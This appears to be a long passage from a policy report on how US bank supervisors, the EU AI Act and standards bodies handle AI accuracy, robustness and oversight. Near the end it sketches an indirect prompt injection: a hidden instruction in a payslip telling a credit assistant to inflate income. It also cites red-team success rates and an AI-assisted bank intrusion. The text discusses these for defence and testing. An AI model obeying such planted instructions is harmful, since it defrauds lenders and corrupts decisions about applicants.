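A bank can get better evidence from its own records, and can collect it faster than a hospital because it handles more cases. An agent that handles 20,000 payments a day can run alongside the existing process, without the power to pay anyone, and process 30,000 cases in a day and a half. If it makes no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 error in 10,000. The existing process also supplies most of the correct answers. However, a day and a half in the middle of the month would include no month-end payroll, and many of the payments may be nearly identical.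 Fraud is harder to test this way because the correct answers arrive late.

### Model risk management from 2011

Banks used statistical models to price loans and detect fraud long before language models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on controlling the risks of such models, usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For 15 years, SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on checking banks' models.

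Under SR 11-7, validating a model had three parts. The first was checking its conceptual soundness, or whether its design made sense. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, reviewers would examine the data, assumptions and formula. They might reject a model built only on loans from years when house prices rose.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of

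√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If defaults were independent, 210 defaults would be unremarkable, but 260 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number. The bank would then have to find out whether the model was wrong or the economy had changed.

Ongoing monitoring means continuing to check the model as customers, products and markets change. SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", in which people who know the subject and do not answer to the model's builders look for faults and have enough authority to get them fixed.

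These ideas fit a language model only in part:

| Check | A model that predicts loan defaults | A language model from an outside developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The bank can inspect the data and the formula | The bank cannot see the training data, and nobody can fully explain how the model reaches an answer |
| Outcomes analysis | Borrowers either repay or default | A summary has no later outcome, so someone has to grade a sample |
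| Ongoing monitoring | The bank watches for changes in borrowers and the economy | The bank also has to watch for changes that the developer makes |

SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but banks had strong reasons to treat it as compulsory. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule. The OCC had already begun to relax it for small banks, clarifying in 2025 that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

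### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

On April 17, 2026, the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but gives banks more freedom in how they apply them. For example, a bank that cannot examine a model's theory might compare its results with those of another model. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

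SR 26-2 also states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, but a footnote adds that supervisors may still act if a bank breaks the law or manages its models so badly that the bank becomes unsafe. An examiner could therefore object to losses that skipping a step in the guidance might cause, though not to the omission itself.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Many of their uses, such as summarizing a customer's complaint, would fall outside the guidance anyway, because it defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". The guidance still covers conventional machine learning, such as a fraud detector that scores each payment.

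SR 26-2 can cover one part of a product and exclude another. Suppose a conventional model gives a payment a fraud score of 87 out of 100, and a language model then reads the customer's history and recommends blocking the account. SR 26-2 applies to the score but not to the recommendation, which the customer will care about most. The excluded part also uses the newer technology, which banks have the least experience with.

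Banks must still manage tools that the guidance excludes. The agencies say that a bank's ordinary risk practices should determine the controls for anything SR 26-2 does not cover. Stanley (2026) makes the same point to bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, published in American Banker. Stanley thinks the agencies were right to remove rules that did not fit language models, but sees a risk in putting nothing in their place. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its agents and who challenges the results, and the bank has to guess which answers will satisfy them.

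Some of the principles in SR 26-2 would still be useful for language models. One is that banks should consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A bank whose customer assistant, fraud reviewer and compliance checker all run on one foundation model faces this risk. Another principle is that a bank remains responsible for validating a product it buys, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret.

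In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", particularly about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December. Agencies normally use the replies to such requests to decide whether to write new guidance.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC went ahead alone on November 4 and published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. Following an executive order that the government published on October 2, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for all the technology that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even simple tools, such as a chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours, whereas researchers usually keep "superintelligence"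 for AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything. The OCC also used SI to help prepare the framework, and says that a person reviewed and approved it.

The framework sets no requirements for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks probably will anyway, because a bank that knows what an examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, also reports that banks typically follow such documents closely.

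The OCC lists 16 components and groups them under six pillars. Two of the components, human controls and cybersecurity, belong to two pillars each.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
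| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

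Model risk management is on the list, so some of what SR 26-2 excluded is covered again, though less strictly. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that model risk management principles "may be instructive", but banks may adapt them for systems that change quickly or give varying answers.

### A simple agent that pays and an advanced model that drafts

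The framework's most useful idea is that a bank may classify the risk of each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

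Some invented figures show why. The simple agent starts 20,000 payments a day and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, at an average loss of $2,000. The drafting model writes 500 memos a day and makes a serious mistake in 2% of them. Staff catch nine in ten of these mistakes, and each one they miss costs $200.

payments agent: 20,000 × 0.0001 × $2,000 = $4,000 a day

drafting model: 500 × 0.02 × 0.1 × $200 = $200 a day

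The agent's error rate is 200 times lower than the drafting model's, but its errors cost the bank 20 times as much in total. A buyer who compared only error rates would wrongly worry more about the drafting model.

Daily averages also leave out the worst case. If the agent got stuck in a loop and sent a mistaken $500 payment every second, it would send $600,000 in the 20 minutes before anyone noticed. A limit of $50,000 an hour, enforced by separate software, would stop it in less than two minutes. The drafting model cannot cause this kind of loss, because nothing happens until a person uses the memo.

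The same three criteria can be applied to other uses in a bank:

| Invented use | Consequence of an error | Agency transferred | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advanced model drafts internal memos | Usually small | Almost none | Staff read every draft |
| An assistant explains fees to customers | Small each time, but many customers may get the same wrong answer | Some, because customers rely on the answers | Staff read a sample |
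| A model recommends which loans to refuse | Serious for the applicant | Little on paper | A loan officer makes the decision |
| A simple agent pays suppliers | Large and hard to reverse | Nearly complete | Staff see the payments afterwards |

The loan model is the hardest to classify. If the loan officer accepts 99% of its recommendations, the model may be making the decisions in practice, much like the diagnostic tools whose advice doctors accepted too readily. An examiner would learn more from how often officers overrule the model, and whether they are right to do so, than from a chart that shows a person in charge.

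Morrison Foerster lists further factors that a bank may consider, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, and what other systems depend on the result. The bank may repeat the assessment after any important change. For instance, letting the drafting model email customers would give it more agency without changing the model itself.

The OCC's approach differs from that of SR 26-2, in which a model's complexity adds to its inherent risk. Both are reasonable for their purpose, because complexity makes a fault harder to find and permissions limit the damage it can do. A bank that looked only at consequences could underestimate the risk of a complicated model whose mistakes go unnoticed.

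### Human control, monitoring and change

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. That person needs both the authority and, as Morrison Foerster put it, the "practical ability to intervene".

The staff time needed for approval depends on volume. If checking a payment takes 30 seconds, checking 20,000 a day takes about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. If only the largest 2% need approval, one person can check them in less than three and a half hours while someone else monitors the rest. Monitoring works only if the agent is slow enough, or its limits are low enough, for the person to act in time. Someone who reads a report each morning cannot in practice stop a payment that went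 out the previous afternoon.

Before a bank deploys a system, it may write down what the system is for, what it must not do, which data and tools it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it. These limits give an examiner something definite to check. For example, if a bank says that its agent pays only approved suppliers, the examiner can ask to see what happened when the bank tried to make the agent pay someone else.

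Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Tracking both makes sense because a payments agent's average performance could stay at 99.99% while it developed a new fault in the few largest transfers. To find such a fault quickly, the bank would have to check more of the large payments than a random sample would include.

The framework also covers what a bank does after a failure. For its more important systems, a bank may test how it would detect and suspend a faulty agent, keep operating without it, and remedy any harm to customers. These arrangements may also cover outside agents that use the bank's channels. For example, a customer's personal agent could misread a bill and pay it twice, and the bank would have to tell a genuine instruction from a mistake or a fraud.

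Nearly every item in the framework is something a bank "may" or "could" do. For example, the OCC does not require a bank to set a separate SI risk appetite, which is the amount of risk its board is willing to accept, but the board may choose to set one. Two sensible banks could therefore read the same paragraph and do different things, and neither would know from the framework how many test cases an examiner would consider enough.

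### The state examiners' guide

Many banks answer mainly to state supervisors rather than the OCC. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) puts the share of US banks under state supervision at about 79%. State-supervised banks' share of customers or money would be much lower, because most very large US banks are national banks.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state agencies, published its own AI guide for examiners on September 16. The guide covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to Targeted News Service. It came out seven weeks before the OCC's framework, which the OCC called the first of its kind.

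Pape reports that the guide contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request, and tiers of risk. It covers generative AI, which the federal agencies had left out of SR 26-2 in April (PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026)). PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the guide as the start of an effort to define AI oversight inside banks and financial technology companies.

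When supervisors publish their questions, even a small bank with no AI specialists can ask its supplier the same questions before signing a contract. However, a bank with both state and federal supervisors may have to explain the same agent under two sets of headings.

### Britain, Singapore and the European Union

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own principles for model risk since May 2024. They cover models with qualitative output as well as numerical estimates, so they fit language models better than the American definition does. Formally, the principles apply only to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Since January 2025, British regulators have been able to supervise outside suppliers directly if the Treasury decides that the financial system depends on them.

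In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed AI guidelines that cover generative AI and agents. Under the guidelines, a financial firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its impact, complexity, and how much the firm relies on it. Impact and reliance are similar to the OCC's criteria, but the OCC would give much less weight to complexity.

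The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is binding law. Financial firms must report major technology incidents, test their systems, keep a register of their technology contracts, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. European authorities can also oversee suppliers they designate as critical, and can use the firms' registers to see when many banks depend on one company. The law therefore addresses the risk of relying on a shared provider more directly than the American documents do. It focuses on whether systems keep working and stay secure, so a model that was always available could meet most of its requirements even if its answers about interest rates were often wrong.

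### Closer questioning by supervisors

US supervisors have been asking banks about AI even where they have put little in writing. Reuters reported in June that they had begun to raise it in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October their questions became more specific. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, describes three top US regulators questioning banks about advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether AI agents took part in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

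The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or breakdown. Some supervisors feared that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage within six months.

These fears come from unnamed people, and no one can check them as a forecast. But the report also mentions a real attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, said that a person probably based in China had used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to break into South Korean banks. The banks' own models were not at fault, so a bank with excellent controls on its own agents could still be vulnerable.

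Recovery plans help with both problems, since a bank needs to restore its records whether an intruder or its own agent has corrupted them. The plan would also have to work without the model. If the staff who used to check payments by hand have left, switching off the agent may stop the payments.

### Flexible guidance or firmer duties

The argument for flexible guidance is that detailed rules go out of date. A 2024 rule requiring banks to set their models' temperature to zero would have sounded sensible, but banks could not follow it with many current reasoning models. Guidance that ranks uses by their consequences will probably last longer.

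Flexible guidance also lets supervisors concentrate on riskier uses. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, favours lighter oversight of low-risk AI. It would be wasteful to make a bank test a meeting-notes tool as thoroughly as an agent that approves transfers. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

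The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to withdraw recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). This objection is serious because the flexible approach depends on examiners' judgment. If the framework sets no requirements and examiners also need unusually strong evidence before objecting, a bank could keep using a risky agent until it caused a loss.

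The industry has written its own, more detailed standard, the *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. It has 230 control objectives, according to Mushahwar and Rippe (2026), who think many financial institutions have a backlog of poorly governed systems and data that were never designed for AI. The list can help a bank find gaps, but meeting all 230 objectives would not show how often the bank's AI agent pays the wrong person.

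The broadest demand came in September from a bipartisan group of 26 state and territorial attorneys general, who told Congress that uncontrolled AI development could threaten the financial system. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what they want from any federal law:

- federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent performance benchmarks
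- government-led investigation of incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free from pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development
- no federal override of state AI laws, and power for state officials to enforce the federal ones

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts this with the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. But the two sides are partly concerned with different companies. Cases such as the break-in at Hugging Face prompted the attorneys general to seek duties for the AI industry, while the banking agencies supervise the banks that buy its products.

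A bank needs both kinds of information. It can decide what its agent may do, cap the payments and train the staff who monitor it, and the OCC's framework is a reasonable guide to that work. But the bank cannot inspect the developer's training data or learn of incidents the developer has not disclosed. Common benchmarks and public incident findings would help every bank address these limits, and would spare thousands of small banks from each testing the same foundation model alone.

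## European law and international technical standards

In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices and other agencies supervise banks. The European Union's AI Act applies the same requirement to both fields, that any AI system it classes as high-risk must be accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify how accurate or robust these systems must be. Standards bodies, in which experts from companies, public authorities and other groups agree on technical rules, are still writing most of those details.

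### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and for consistent performance throughout a system's life. This duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. Under a separate article, the instructions must also cover the robustness and security that the provider tested.

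A hospital will therefore get figures but may not be able to compare them. One supplier of pneumonia software could declare 95% accuracy and another 90% sensitivity, and both would have complied with the article. The Act requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks but sets no deadline for them.

Article 15 also divides the subject differently from most researchers, treating resistance to errors, faults and difficult operating conditions as robustness, and resistance to attackers as cybersecurity. A patient's misspelt message would test a system's robustness, while hidden instructions in a referral letter would test its cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in how the Act handles both.

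### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses, but they qualify under different rules. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law already requires an outside body to assess that device. Credit scoring is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes it.

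| | AI medical device | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Product safety law requires an outside assessment | Annex III lists the use |
| Who assesses it before release | A notified body | The provider itself |
| When Article 15 applies | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

A notified body is an organisation a government designates to check products against EU law. The Council of the EU counted 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for laboratory tests, and described bottlenecks in certification. A bank that builds its own credit model does not have to wait for a notified body, because it assesses the model itself, and its supervisor can inspect the work later.

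The list in Annex III omits some uses of AI that could cause large financial losses. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud and does not mention agents that pay suppliers. Such an agent could lose far more money in an afternoon than a faulty credit model, yet Article 15 would not apply to it. Under the American framework for bank examiners, which ranks uses by their consequences, the agent would be the greater risk.

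### The dates now in force

Article 15 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, changed these dates, citing the late standards as one reason. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, confirms the two dates in the table.

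Companies designing AI medical devices know when Article 15 of the AI Act should apply to them, but not how much of it will. A new paragraph, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission to limit parts of the Act, including Article 15, where product law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also change how the Act lists device law.

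Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. This is a fair criticism of the law, which she considers too demanding. But providers required to comply in August 2026 would have had no European robustness standard to follow, so the extra time has some value if the standards bodies use it.

### How a standard turns a duty into a test

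The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers a particular article. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft and opens it to public comment. Once the standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its system meets the article the standard covers. The provider may choose another method but then has to show that the method is good enough. For a small device company, the presumption could replace a long argument with a notified body about what "appropriate" means.

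The European Commission described its checklist for reviewing standards in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence of the company that makes it. When the Commission applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

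### The state of the European standards

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards supporting the AI Act. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es) reports that the Commission cited the first AI standard, EN 18286, in the Official Journal in October 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its design, testing and record-keeping. A provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act's quality management requirements, but not with Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

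Work on robustness is at a much earlier stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, describes a joint part on accuracy and robustness that began in May 2025 and was to contain "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply to every sector. The committee has since split the two topics, and DIN lists robustness as a separate project, EN 18229-5. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both.

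The quality management standard took about a year to go from public comment to publication in the Official Journal. At that pace, the robustness draft would have to be ready for comment by about the end of 2026 to help credit-scoring providers before their deadline. That is unlikely because the project is only four months old, although medical device makers have eight more months.

The cybersecurity standard is further along. JTC 21 submitted a full draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, for comment in May 2026, and the standard is listed for publication in January 2027. The draft requires the provider to identify the system's weak points, the likely attacks and the resulting risks, then choose and test measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection but has about one page on the threats specific to generative models.

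To save time, CEN and CENELEC may skip the final vote on a draft standard if the responses to it are positive. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments would then be held for the next version. A provider could therefore gain a presumption of conformity by following a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out, unless the Commission refused to cite it.

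CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidelines, which it could fall back on if the standards are still late in 2027. A lender could use them to decide what evidence to collect, but following them would not create a presumption that the evidence is sufficient.

### Between the system provider and the model developer

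The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, its term for foundation models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every developer must document its model and give information to the companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and test them, including against attacks.

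The voluntary code of practice for developers mostly concerns how they manage systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how a developer should divide four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. A developer could do all four well and still sell a model that often overlooks drug allergies.

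| Problem | Provider of the high-risk system | Developer of the general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical assistant overlooks allergies | Must make the product accurate enough | Has no duty to reach any level of medical accuracy |
| A new version of the model answers differently | Must keep the product's performance consistent | Must keep its documentation up to date |
| A patient asks a general chatbot about chest pain | There may be no high-risk system, and so no such provider | Has only its general duties |

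The Act tries to close the first two gaps by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier of a component promises to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. This will help a provider with enough bargaining power, but a ten-person company that buys access to a model on standard terms may get little more than the public documentation.

The third gap arises because classification depends on a product's intended purpose. As under the FDA's rules, a chatbot sold for diagnosis is a medical device, but a general chatbot may not be.

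A deployer can also become a provider without realising it. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a company takes on a provider's duties if it adapts someone else's system to a high-risk use. If a bank bought a general office assistant and had its staff use it to rank loan applicants, the bank itself would have to meet the requirements of Article 15, without access to the model's training data.

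As of October 2026, no European standard for general-purpose models was in development, because the Commission had not requested one. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the code of practice, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity.

### What ISO/IEC and NIST have written

Companies worldwide use standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Their joint AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority. One of the best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI but does not set a limit on how often a product may fail.

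The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management but rejected it because the standard and the law define risk differently and have different aims. An international certificate can therefore be useful to a buyer without bringing the supplier any closer to compliance in Europe.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models. Part 1 is a report that gives background on existing ways to assess robustness (CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023)). Part 2 covers how to choose and apply formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*). A typical property to prove is

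f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an input, x′ is a changed version, and ε is the largest change allowed. For an X-ray classifier, ε might limit how much lighter or darker each pixel can become. A proof would then cover every combination of changes within that limit, which are too many to test. It would not show that the original diagnosis was right, and the engineer still has to choose ε and the images.

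Proofs of this kind don't work well for language models because the networks are enormous and a small change to a text is hard to define. Deleting "no" from "no penicillin allergy" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Standards that would fit language models better, including the 42119 series on testing AI and one on evaluating language-processing systems, were still in development in July.

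In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance. Its risk management framework describes how an organisation can set responsibilities and identify, measure and act on risks. Its taxonomy of attacks, last revised in 2025, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, it separates poisoning from prompt injection, and attackers who can inspect a model from those who can only send it messages. Testing companies that use these categories can at least tell whether they tested the same kind of attack.

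In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards, which also covers how agents identify themselves and work with one another. Neither step set a test that an agent must pass.

| Document | Terms | Process | Test method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Partly | No | No | No |
| EN 18286, quality management | Yes | Yes | No | No |
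| prEN 18282, cybersecurity (draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by type of attack | Has a clause on acceptance criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Some | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | Yes | Partly | Yes, mainly proofs | No, the user chooses ε |
| NIST risk management framework | Some | Yes | No | No |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Yes | No | No | No |

The draft on cybersecurity comes closest to setting a pass mark, but its acceptance criteria take up less than a page and have to cover everything from surgical robots to exam marking. The provider will therefore probably have to choose most of the numbers.

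### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC consist of 34 national standards bodies (Kroet, 2025), which appoint the experts who write the drafts. Companies can nominate their own staff as experts. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, but they do not vote or write the text.

In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it had no official figures, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because a headcount does not show who writes the drafts or attends every meeting, and an "independent" expert may have industry clients.

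Outsiders cannot easily check who the committee's experts work for. Its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. Drafts are also confidential until the public comment stage.

The complaint asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with much of the technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it does not explain why the experts' employers should be kept secret.

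Groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment also take part, supported by EU grants totalling about €4.2 million a year for standards of every kind. Some have real influence; the small firms' group, for example, leads the working group on risk and quality management. But the Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part make it hard for such groups to contribute.

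Small technical choices can determine whether a developer's model meets a standard. If a draft limited the attack success rate for prompt injection to 5%, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed in Gray Swan's tests with one attempt and failed badly with 100. An expert who persuaded the group to write "per attempt" could decide the result without changing the limit, and few people outside the group would notice. Neither the complaint nor the Commission's reply establishes that a company has done this.

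The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews finished standards. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Reviewing finished standards can catch one that contradicts the law, but the law's term "appropriate" is so broad that a lenient limit might not contradict it.

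### One requirement from law to test

Suppose a lender builds an assistant that reads applicants' payslips and recommends a credit score. An applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip file for the model to report a higher income. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its output by exploiting its weaknesses.

Under the draft cybersecurity standard, the lender would list uploaded files as a weak point and indirect prompt injection as a threat. In response, it might use ordinary software to extract the income figure and compare it with bank records. Testers would state how much they assume an attacker knows and then attack the assistant, and the lender would compare the result with its acceptance criteria.

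Someone has to decide what share of attack scenarios may succeed, and two lenders could follow every step of the process and keep excellent records yet choose very different limits. Suppose each lender tests separate attack scenarios, with 15 attempts at each. One decides that attackers may succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios, and the other accepts 10%. By the formula for tests with no failures, the first needs 299 scenarios without a successful attack and the second only 29. If 1,000 dishonest applicants later tried similar attacks, the evidence would be consistent with nearly 10 successes at the first lender and nearly 100 at the second.

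The main argument for numerical thresholds is that they give every provider the same target, let buyers compare products, and are harder to satisfy with paperwork. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows the weakness of requirements without thresholds. One item asks whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports, so a provider whose report showed terrible results would still earn a "yes".

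Thresholds have serious problems too. A limit that suits credit scoring may be far too loose for insulin doses, and a single standard for all high-risk systems cannot set a sensible number for each. Developers would train their models for the official test, and a limit based on the attacks of 2026 could be largely obsolete by 2028. Proving compliance for the rarest and most dangerous errors may require an impractical number of cases. Even IEC 61508 relies mostly on working methods rather than numerical limits for software.

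Process rules handle change better, and they make a provider look for dangers that nobody has measured yet. An agent with a new kind of tool would need a fresh risk assessment under the draft standard, whereas a fixed test might not cover the tool at all.

It is probably better to standardise the measurement and let each field set the limit. A European standard could fix how many attempts an attacker gets, whether the attacks adapt, and what counts as a successful attack, and require the provider to publish the result next to its own limit. This would fit the Commission's demand for reproducible tests and let a hospital compare two products even if their makers had chosen different limits.

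Someone independent would then need to question the limits themselves. A notified body can do this for a medical device before patients use it. For credit scoring, the lender that chooses the limit also decides whether its system meets it, and the supervisor may not check until applicants have received their scores.
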